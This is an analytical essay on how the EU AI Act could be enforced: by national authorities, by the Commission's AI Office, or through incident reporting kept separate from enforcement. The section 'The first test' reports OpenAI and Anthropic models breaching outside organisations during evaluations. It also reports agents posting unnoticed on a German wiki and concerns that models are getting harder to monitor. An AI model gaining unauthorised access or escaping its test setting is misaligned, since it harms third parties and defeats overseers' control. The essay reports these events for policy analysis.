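The Board's recent meetings fit this description. According to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026), the Commission presented advances in the most capable AI systems on 17 September 2026 and discussed recent incidents. Members then discussed how to evaluate and control such systems. They also covered cooperation in market surveillance and an idea for lending staff from national authorities to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces the AI Act within EU institutions.

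Incidents came up again on 18 November in a general review of AI developments, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Board also endorsed new rules under which members will elect a chair for two years. This should bring some continuity, since the chair has changed more often until now.

Neither account describes the Board as coordinating a response to an incident. The September discussion seems to have concerned the most advanced models, which the AI Office supervises. It offers little evidence of how national authorities would cooperate over exam software or a recruitment tool.

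Article 74(11) of the AI Act also lets national authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations into a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in two or more member states. The AI Office must provide coordination support. In the exam case, Portuguese officials could study the essays while Estonian officials examined the company's tests. The Act therefore already provides for the joint investigations that the European Parliament still wants for the ECN. But the article doesn't oblige Estonia to join, and it doesn't provide for a joint decision.

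### How one state's measure can spread

The most developed part of the network is the procedure in Articles 79 and 81, which legislators took from EU product safety law. The procedure starts when an authority has good reason to think that an AI system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The Portuguese authority would evaluate whether the exam software complies with the Act and work with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

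If the software does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, which may be shorter under other EU product laws. If the problem extends beyond Portugal, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered. The company must then fix every affected system it has sold in the EU, including those in Spain and Italy.

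If the company refuses, insisting that "fato" is a spelling mistake, the Portuguese authority must take provisional measures, such as a ban on the software in Portugal, and notify the Commission and the other states without undue delay. The notice identifies the system and the alleged fault, and includes the company's arguments. The Commission or any other authority can object within three months. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must take suitable measures in their own markets.

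If Estonia objects, the Commission consults the Portuguese authority and the company, and decides within six months of the original notice whether the ban is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the software; otherwise, Portugal must lift the ban. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation or social scoring, the limits fall to 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

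In one respect this is stronger than the ECN. An unchallenged Portuguese ban obliges all the other national authorities to act, whereas a Dutch decision against a cartel does not oblige the Belgian authority to do anything. A small authority can therefore start a process that protects people across the EU without the Commission having to take over the case. An objection doesn't suspend the Portuguese ban, so a company can't keep selling in Portugal while the Commission decides by getting a friendly authority elsewhere to object.

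The procedure is less useful for early coordination because it brings in the other states after one authority has reached a finding, and a contested case can take more than half a year. If Portugal notified its ban in May, the Commission could wait until November to decide, after Spanish pupils had sat their summer exams. Spain could act on its own before then, but the procedure would not require it to.

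It also leaves no measure for anyone to contest if an authority closes a file or never opens one. Other authorities can step in only if they know something went wrong, and the ECN has a similar weakness.

The procedure does not apply to products covered by medical device law or another EU product law that already has an equivalent procedure, which authorities use instead. An AI network would have to connect to those older systems or it would miss many of the most serious injuries.

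### How many authorities are ready

The argument from capacity holds only if national authorities exist and have staff who can investigate. Member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025. About a week earlier, Pinto found that 21 of the 27 had not submitted a national law to implement the Act and that 13 had announced no authorities. Even some of the 14 arrangements that Pinto could study were tentative. Bulgaria's came from a minor party in parliament, and Germany's from a draft that predated the 2025 election.

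Member states were slow to designate their authorities. Each must name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact with the Commission and other countries' authorities. The Commission's public list had eight of these contact points in March 2026, according to Marcelin, and a copy from April marked three of the eight as awaiting final adoption. That month, Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) covered 19 countries and found national AI laws in place only in Denmark, Finland and Italy, with proposals in nine more.

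By 1 September the situation had improved considerably according to Cabas Arráiz's database, in which Bulgaria was the only member state without a defined structure. But *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on the Commission's list of 7 September, several states still had no authority and more were waiting for final approval. The two results are compatible because Cabas Arráiz looked for national decisions and official announcements, some of which had not yet reached the Commission, whereas the Commission lists what governments have notified. Nearly every state now seems to have a plan, but well under 27 had completed the formal steps by September.

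Denmark was one of the three countries with a national AI law in April. But in August the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor and that people there had no route for complaints. Counting national laws can therefore mislead, because a law can evidently be in force before anyone is ready to enforce all of the Act.

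The AI Board has repeatedly discussed the appointment of national authorities. Its members compared national plans in March 2025. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports that they discussed progress in June 2026, and they returned to the subject in November. An authority without a legal mandate can attend these meetings but cannot order a company to withdraw a product.

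### Two thousand authorities

CMS found around 2,000 market surveillance authorities that can enforce the AI Act, or more than 70 per member state on average, which is surprising if the problem is a shortage of authorities. Cabas Arráiz lists 41. The counts differ mostly because they use different definitions. CMS includes every body that already checks some kind of product under EU law, from toys to lifts, reasoning that it will also check the AI in that product. Cabas Arráiz includes only bodies with a dedicated role under the Act.

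CMS's examples include the Hellenic Recycling Agency in Greece and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Such bodies may be good at their present jobs, and a market inspector in Madeira can visit a shop there faster than anyone from Brussels. But not all of the 2,000 authorities have a team that can test a machine-learning system. Although the Act can give them access to a provider's source code, CMS doubts that most could understand it.

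There are also 208 authorities that protect fundamental rights, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Portugal has 14, so in the exam case someone has to work out which of them to involve before a Portuguese official reads any essays.

Competition law is much simpler. Most member states have one main competition authority, whose staff specialise in the same two prohibitions and similar national ones, so officials in the ECN know whom to call. The AI Act's national contact points are meant to make up for the lack of a single main authority in each state. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. Its *Single Point of Contact* describes it as the central contact for the AI Office and other states' authorities. The contact points reduce 2,000 possible contacts to 27, but add a step. A warning from a Portuguese school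 might pass through an education inspectorate and the Portuguese contact point to the Spanish one, which must then find the right body in Spain. An AI network would need rules for allocating cases within countries as well as between them.

How much local knowledge an authority brings also depends on how its government divides the work. Nine of the countries in Cullen International's survey have given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators, which speak the local language and have engineers but know little about exams or hospitals. Sector regulators know their fields, but each may see too few AI cases to justify hiring a specialist. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency to concentrate expertise, though CMS notes that the draft Spanish law leaves some systems to other bodies. Most countries will need an authority with technical expertise and a sector regulator to work on the same case.

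It is unclear how many people will do this work. Article 70 of the Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure, and to report on these resources to the Commission every two years. But the Act does not quantify "adequate", and there appears to be no public comparison of staffing across the member states. National authorities together plausibly have more capacity than the Commission, especially for visits and interviews, but for technical investigation this is still a guess.

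National authorities can request advice from the AI Act's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which also supports the AI Office. Pinto sees this as a way to give every member state equal access to expertise. The panel would help an authority in Lisbon with a difficult question about training data, but 60 experts who also advise the AI Office could not examine hundreds of routine incidents.

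### Does the weak start matter?

Supporters of a network can reply that competition authorities also started weak. The authorities of the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 began applying EU competition law the day they joined, with little experience of it and without some of the powers that the ECN+ Directive later guaranteed. If the EU had waited until every authority was ready, the network might never have begun. Authorities learned by working on cases together, and the Commission could step in when one of them struggled.

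AI authorities also have time to prepare, since the Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules and the first years may bring few reports. Some of the 2,000 bodies have decades of experience with dangerous products, so they already know how to order a recall and check that a company has carried it out, which competition authorities rarely do.

Still, the new members' competition authorities had more experience in 2004 than the comparison suggests. Hungary and Poland had set theirs up around 1990, and all ten countries had spent years bringing their competition laws into line with the EU's before they joined. Their officials had already handled cartels and dominant companies under national law. By contrast, an education inspectorate that receives its first AI incident report in 2028 may never have investigated any software.

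The bigger difference is that market surveillance authorities have less control over which cases they handle. In 2004, a competition authority with six investigators could pick one promising cartel case, spend two years on it and learn from the experience. If providers report four incidents in one week to a market surveillance authority with six inspectors, the seven-day limit applies to each one.

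## The case for enforcement by the Commission's AI Office

The evidence in the exam case was mostly in schools, but a fault in a general-purpose model can look quite different. Suppose a company in California updates the model behind its chatbot one night, and the new version starts confusing the two units Europeans use for blood sugar. Patients in France mostly use one unit and patients in Sweden the other. By the next evening, doctors are treating people in Lyon who took too much insulin on the chatbot's advice and people in Malmö who took too little.

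If one change to a model causes incidents in both France and Sweden, the same few engineers in California can undo it, but the French and Swedish authorities could each spend weeks on what looks like a separate problem. An office that received every report could see the connection sooner and would have to question the company only once.

If 27 authorities investigated the chatbot, each would need the company's test results and someone able to interpret them, and the last few would learn almost nothing new. The authorities could also order different corrections, and a company can't sensibly run 27 versions of a large model, even if it can adapt exam software to one country's spelling.

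The AI Office also has few companies to supervise. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other suppliers, although the Commission has not published the list. One office can get to know a few dozen companies. Far more companies build products on their models, so supervising the models well also protects the people who use those products.

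Expertise is even scarcer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's unit for the most advanced models as small and the pool of independent evaluators as even smaller. If the Commission has trouble finding such people, Latvia and Malta are unlikely to find it easier. Christoph also argues that fines imposed centrally avoid the fragmentation that has slowed data protection enforcement, which depends on 27 national authorities.

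Even a close copy of the ECN would probably assign the chatbot case to the Commission, since the case affects more than three member states and raises a new problem. The remaining disagreement is over whether national authorities should be able to act as well, for instance if the Commission is slow.

### What the AI Office controls alone

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* already gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. National authorities cannot use these powers themselves, but they can ask the Commission to use them when they need help with their own tasks. The Portuguese authority might do so if a recruitment tool failed and the underlying model seemed to be the cause.

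The duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers, each stronger than the one before:

- **Information (Article 91).** The AI Office can demand technical documents, test reports and summaries of training data.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
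- **Measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission can also impose it on a company that refuses a corrective measure or supplies incomplete information. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The limit is lower than the 10% maximum that competition authorities must be able to impose, but few companies would treat a fine of 3% as a routine expense.

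The AI Office intends to start with technical talks with companies, not fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls such talks the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which they are not enough.

The AI Omnibus extended this exclusive role from models to some of the products built on them. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission already supervises those platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content and platforms.

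National authorities, rather than the AI Office, still supervise several kinds of system built on a provider's own model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, AI used to run critical infrastructure, and systems for the administration of justice. They also include systems that police and border authorities provide, and certain systems that banks and insurers provide. The preamble, published on EUR-Lex, explains that specialised supervision already exists in some of these fields.

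| Product | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model | AI Office |
| Chatbot from the model's own provider | AI Office |
| AI feature in a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Recruitment tool that another company builds on the model | National authority |
| Medical device with AI | National authority |
| AI system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

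The transfer mostly concerns providers. If a clinic in Lyon used the chatbot to advise its patients, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot's provider in California, while the French authority would supervise the clinic. Both would need to take part in any investigation into who was at fault.

For the systems it took over, the AI Office also gained powers that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also ask a national authority to inspect for them. These powers are close to the Commission's in competition law, but much of the evidence about an American or Chinese model will be outside the EU, where European officials cannot search offices.

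In competition law, the Commission decides case by case whether to take over from national authorities. Under Articles 75 and 88 of the AI Act, national authorities have no power over the matter from the start, even if the AI Office never opens a case.

### The first test

The AI Office faced a serious case almost as soon as it could enforce anything. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

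It is hard to say which national authority should have handled either case. Both developers are in California, the models were not specific to any one country's market, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. A network would have had to choose one before starting work, whereas the AI Office was already the designated authority for both companies.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. Press accounts conflict on whether it also reported its agents' activity on a dormant German-language wiki, where they spent two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and exchanged messages. In early September, The Next Web wrote that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed a report about the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* said that OpenAI had not reported the incident.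 The Commission also told Euractiv that it had received no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents had targeted in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw there.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incidents" narrowly. That interpretation is easy to defend when nobody can identify any harm, as with the wiki. But the AI Office can hardly judge whether there was harm if it first hears of an incident from the press.

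The Commission responded in stages. On 29 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also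 asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings.

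By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's announcement, which is quick for a competition case but slow for an incident. Central enforcement avoided a dispute over competence, but it did not produce a fast decision, even though the AI Office had only one set of rules and a handful of companies to deal with.

The timing of the incidents could also limit any fine. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach twelve days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the wiki and RubyGems incidents happened earlier in the year. The companies already had duties at that time, but they could argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct that ended before it had the power to impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after 2 August, such as weak safeguards or a required report that a company still had not filed.

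### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The companies also have a more basic defence, that the Act does not apply to internal tests at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model is placed on the market when a company first makes it available in the EU for distribution or use. Huxiu concludes from these definitions that the duties on safety testing and incident reports seem to apply only to released models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

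Article 2(8) supports the same conclusion, since it excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. Although a model that enters another company's servers is operating in the real world, an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

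Other parts of the Act support a broader reading. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release.

A third argument concerns models that companies keep in-house. Under the Act's preamble, a model used for purely internal processes is exempt from the duties only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to build the products it sells may not qualify for this exemption. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because it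 stays in-house.

Bastians and Herbosch take a position between the narrow and the broad reading. They think OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that the Act may not cover the next one. If they are right, the duty to report depends on circumstances that have little to do with how dangerous a model is. A company could then keep its riskiest model unreleased and owe the AI Office less information about it than about a weaker model it sells.

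The Commission may try to avoid the Act's exclusion of research by focusing on a company's conduct as a whole. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in the EU, so they are providers under the Act whatever the status of the model being tested. The Commission could argue that a provider's duty to manage risk also applies while it develops the next version. The word "development" in Article 55 makes this argument plausible, but the exclusion is explicit, and the outcome in court is hard to predict.

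The exemption would be just as much of a problem for a network, because it limits what the Act covers, whoever enforces it. A network could make the problem worse for a while if the Dutch authority treated escaped test models as covered and the Irish authority did not. With a single enforcer, there would be only one interpretation to challenge. Legislators could also settle whether the Act covers these models. Huxiu notes that a new Illinois law expressly covers the development of models, although its main disclosure duties still begin with deployment.

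### The same move in consumer law

Central enforcement is also gaining ground in EU consumer law. National authorities enforce that law through the Consumer Protection Cooperation network. The Commission can alert them to a practice that affects much of the EU and coordinate their response, but it cannot fine the company. A proposal of November 2026 would let it do so.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how national enforcement can produce unequal results for the same misconduct. The company put the same software for cheating emissions tests into cars sold throughout Europe. The Italian authority fined it €5 million for misleading consumers, the Dutch authority €450,000 and the Polish authority about €28 million. In 2021 the Commission and the EU's network of consumer authorities asked Volkswagen to compensate buyers across the EU, but the company was willing to pay only those who had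 lived in Germany when they bought their cars.

This network resembles the AI Act's network more closely than the ECN does. Its members are varied national bodies that deal with products sold in many countries at once, and the Commission mainly coordinates. The AI Act's definition of a widespread infringement closely follows the one in the consumer rules. If this kind of network struggles with large companies, an AI network of the same design probably would too.

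But the proposal is not yet law, and the Commission would gain power from it, as with the Omnibus. The proposal also supports the case for central fining powers more than the case for central control, and the ECN already combines such powers with national ones. The difficulties of the consumer network are a better reason to give the Commission a strong role in an AI network than to exclude other authorities.

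### A small office with a large mandate

The most practical objection is that the AI Office is understaffed. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, and the Omnibus has added chatbots and AI on large platforms to the Office's work. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even 160 would be few if a popular chatbot began to harm people in every member state while two other investigations were open.

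Supporters can reply that dividing these specialists among the member states would be worse, because 160 would come to fewer than six per country, and the present 36 to little more than one. The AI Office can also borrow investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree. When an AI system breaks the rules, the office can recover the full cost of its work from the company, but only after a successful case, so the money won't pay for the staff needed to build one. The Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for the office without giving a figure, and the Act is just as vague about resources for national authorities.

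Experience under the Digital Services Act suggests that more staff would not guarantee quick enforcement. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings against a large platform, X, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Christoph notes that the team responsible was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience with competition cases.

### Pressure from Washington

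Centralisation also means that anyone who wants to stop a case needs to pressure only one institution. Most leading providers are American, and the Commission negotiates trade with the United States for the EU. In September 2025 it reportedly delayed a competition fine on Google for several days because its trade commissioner was worried about a tariff deal. It then fined Google €2.95 billion, and President Trump threatened new trade measures in response.

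The same conflict could arise over AI. Uuk's newsletter reports that the Commission is renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, for which it needs American support, while it decides whether to open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. A commissioner could reasonably think that an agreement would do more for safety than a fine, and put off the fine.

National competition authorities have some protection from this, since the ECN+ Directive forbids governments from giving them instructions in individual cases. The AI Office has no comparable independence from the Commission. It is one of the Commission's departments, and the commissioners who take its most important decisions are politicians with other goals.

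But the Google case also supports enforcement by the Commission. The Commission did impose the fine, and it could do so knowing that any American retaliation would be directed at the whole EU. A small country whose economy depends on a few American technology companies might have found the same decision much harder. The Commission is probably better able to withstand pressure than most individual governments, but if it gives way, no national authority can take up the case.

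### Far from the harm

The other weakness of central enforcement is its distance from the people who are harmed. If a doctor in Malmö reports the chatbot to a Swedish authority, that authority cannot use the AI Act to order the provider to do anything. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request through the Swedish contact point, and the AI Office must take "utmost account" of it. But the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time for patients who are still using the chatbot.

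The four months are a maximum, and a competent office would answer a request about insulin within days. Not everything has to pass through national authorities, either. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an online tool that lets anyone complain directly to the AI Office about the AI systems it supervises. Whistleblowers and companies that build products on someone else's model have separate channels. The tool and these channels make the office easier to reach, though a patient who has never heard of it is unlikely to use them.

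It would be more reliable to let national authorities order short emergency measures while the AI Office decides. The Swedish authority could, for example, suspend the chatbot's health advice in Sweden for two weeks. The AI Office would keep the investigation and the final decision, so the company would not face 27 inquiries. The present text does not allow this, because the AI Office's exclusive competence covers urgent measures as well as fines.

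National authorities could help less with incidents inside AI laboratories. Outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, and no authority in Germany or Brussels had noticed them. The AI Office mostly learns about such events from the companies, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation afterwards. The Future Society, Pour Demain and others therefore ask the EU, in an open letter to its leaders summarised by Uuk, to build its own capacity to check what companies say. Until it does, the AI Office will depend heavily on reports from companies it may later have to fine.

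## The case for keeping incident reports apart from enforcement

Whether national authorities or the AI Office enforce the AI Act, companies have to report incidents to a body that can punish them. Supporters of a third approach think this is a mistake. They argue that people report more, and earlier, when a report does not start a case against them, and that preventing accidents matters more than punishing those responsible. However well the ECN's members cooperate, these supporters consider it the wrong model because its members are all enforcers.

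Suppose an ambulance service in Graz uses software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The software ranks a man with chest pain low because it misunderstands his dialect, but the dispatcher overrides it and the man survives. Because the error did no harm, nobody has to report this near miss. A voluntary report would give an authority written evidence that the product is faulty, so the software company's lawyers will probably tell it to fix the fault quietly. A rival whose software in Bolzano uses the same speech recognition would then not learn of the fault until a patient died there.

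Near misses are much more common than accidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and rail, and concluded that systems rarely succeed at both teaching safety lessons and holding companies to account. For example, a regulator will get few voluntary reports if people expect to be fined for what they report. The two goals could therefore require separate systems.

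Others apply this argument to the EU. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Chatzipanagiotis wants the AI Act to separate reporting from liability and independent bodies to investigate incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which concerns security incidents involving AI agents, suggests applying the approach of the EU's aviation rules to Article 73. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) makes a milder proposal, suggesting liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. This would leave the regulator in charge of the reports.

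The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 combines the goals that these proposals would separate. Its stated purposes include making providers take responsibility for their products and letting authorities take corrective measures.

### Aviation

Under *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2014), the sole purpose of reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, "not to attribute blame or liability". Individuals such as pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and ground crew must tell their employer within 72 hours about any listed event that may pose a significant risk, such as a near collision. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the national authority, or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) if it certified the company. People outside these groups can report voluntarily.

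Each member state decides whether its aviation regulator, its accident investigators or another independent body receives the reports. Regulators can therefore see the reports, but the EU restricts how they can use them. In the United States, by contrast, airline staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

The national authority stores each report without personal details and copies it to a European Central Repository within 30 days. Every aviation safety regulator and accident investigation body in the EU can read it there. If an authority sees that another country may need to act, it must alert that country as soon as possible. A network of analysts from the Commission, EASA and the national authorities studies the combined data for hazards that no single country would notice. If similar rules covered the software in Graz, Italian officials could read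 about the chest pain call within weeks.

Authorities may not use a report to assign blame. They cannot use it in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the person who wrote it or anyone it mentions. They also may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report. These protections do not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and they do not affect national criminal law or victims' right to sue. Authorities can still act on a report to make an airline fix a dangerous fault.

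The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that reports entering the repository rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. This was more than the evaluators' forecast for a Europe without the Regulation, and the reports were about 10% more complete. People will evidently report in large numbers under such a system, but the Regulation also broadened the duty to report, so the protections may explain only part of the increase. The evaluators could not be certain whether the extra reports had reduced accidents.

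The protections were patchy. Eleven member states had not designated a body to uphold them, and only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew of such a body in their country. Only seven states had any arrangement with their courts and prosecutors about the use of reports. Even so, the European Commission found that authorities appeared to use the data in the repository strictly for safety.

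Some countries put reports into the repository without alerting the country concerned, which then did not know they were there. Authorities also complained that collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis. An AI database run this way might not prevent a death in Bolzano even if it contained the report from Graz.

### Cybersecurity

The NIS2 Directive is the EU's general law on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. A company covered by the directive must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. It sends these reports to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), or to a supervisory authority that must forward them to the CSIRT.

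The team or authority must respond, if possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and give advice on limiting the damage if the company asks. A hospital with locked computers therefore has a practical reason to report quickly. The AI Act has no similar provision. An AI provider usually knows its own system better than any authority, but it could still benefit from hearing that a competitor had the same problem last month.

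If an incident affects other countries, the recipient of the report must inform them and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The teams also exchange technical information through the CSIRTs network, whose secretariat ENISA provides. This network is closer than the ECN to what supporters of separation want, because its members' main job is to contain attacks. But the separation is incomplete, because a government can place its team inside the authority that supervises companies.

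Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not by itself increase a company's liability. But if the report reveals that the company neglected its security, the supervisor can still fine it for the neglect. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can also report near misses voluntarily, and doing so cannot impose extra obligations on them.

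There is little evidence yet on how well this works. The Commission's first review of NIS2 is not due until October 2027, and many governments were late to write the directive into national law. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them.

### The single entry point

A cyberattack on a bank can trigger reporting duties under several EU laws at once. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single online portal for these reports, run by ENISA, as part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Omnibus. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws that the portal would cover, including NIS2 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but not the AI Act. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the AI Act to be added.

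Even if it covered the AI Act, the portal would not keep reports away from enforcers. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that, under the proposal, ENISA would forward NIS2 reports to the same national bodies as before, and deadlines would not change. The main benefit would be less duplicated paperwork.

That benefit may also be smaller than it sounds. CENTR, which represents Europe's national internet domain registries, argues that a company usually has to report cyber incidents and data breaches to only one member state, because supervision depends on where the company is established. If so, a portal would help AI providers more than it would help these companies, since Article 73 can require providers to report the same incident to several countries.

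Several governments consider the portal too complex and fear that it could endanger national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council agreed on a position that would replace the EU portal with entry points in each member state. The European Parliament has yet to agree on its position, and on 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks there had paused because of a dispute within the largest political group. A common portal is therefore not close. Governments that refuse to send reports of cyberattacks straight to an EU agency may be just as reluctant when the report concerns AI in a power grid.

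### Medical devices

Regulation 2017/745 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents with medical devices to the authority of the country where the incidents happened. The AI Act's deadlines closely follow this regulation's, but the Act defines a serious incident more narrowly. Under the device rules, an incident is also serious if it "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. If the software in Graz were a medical device, its maker would probably have had to report the call about chest pain. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in certain minor incidents, which could reveal a fault before it injures anyone badly.

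The EU has long planned to let national authorities see each other's reports in a common database called Eudamed. Four parts of it became mandatory in May 2026, but not the part for incident reports. Until companies have to use that part, authorities depend more on sharing reports directly.

When the same device raises concern in several countries, the authorities coordinate their assessments and can choose one authority to lead. Unless they agree otherwise, the authority in the country where the manufacturer has its registered office leads. The others can still assess the risk and order measures to protect patients. Article 73 of the AI Act has no such default. The drawback of the default is that it gives the lead to the manufacturer's home country, which may have the most to lose from a recall.

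Manufacturers' reports go to the authorities that enforce the device rules, so they can lead to penalties under national law. The standard form includes a disclaimer that submitting it does not mean the manufacturer has concluded that its device failed or caused harm. Of the three systems, this one is the closest to Article 73. It is also the hardest for supporters of separation to explain, because manufacturers do report to authorities that can act against them.

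The American experience is similar. Manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply an estimated 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite. This shows that a mandatory system can collect a lot of information, but it doesn't show how much manufacturers leave out. Europe appears to have no complete count of reports and no good estimate of how many are missing.

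### What the AI rules have borrowed

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides a small part of this protection. Its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this encourages companies to report doubtful cases, because reporting them does not look like a concession.

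The statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing does not otherwise restrict what the AI Office can do with the report. If a company reports that someone stole its model's weights after an engineer switched off a safeguard, the AI Office cannot treat the report as a confession, but it can ask why the safeguard was off and open a case based on the answer. Aviation law would limit the use of the report itself, and a cautious lawyer would value that limit far more than a promise about admissions.

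The Code also uses near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis finds three places where they matter: when a company identifies the risks of its models, decides whether to reassess its whole safety framework, or updates its report on a particular model. As act legal points out, the company's duty to track and document serious incidents also applies throughout a model's life, not only after release.

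But most of this information stays inside the company. An AI laboratory may learn from its own near miss without any other laboratory hearing of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries commonly have one. The paper also raises the question of where a near miss ends and an incident begins. A near collision between aircraft is easy to recognise, but a chatbot may give thousands of wrong answers a day that could hurt someone who believed them. Without a strict definition of a near miss, there would be too many reports to read.

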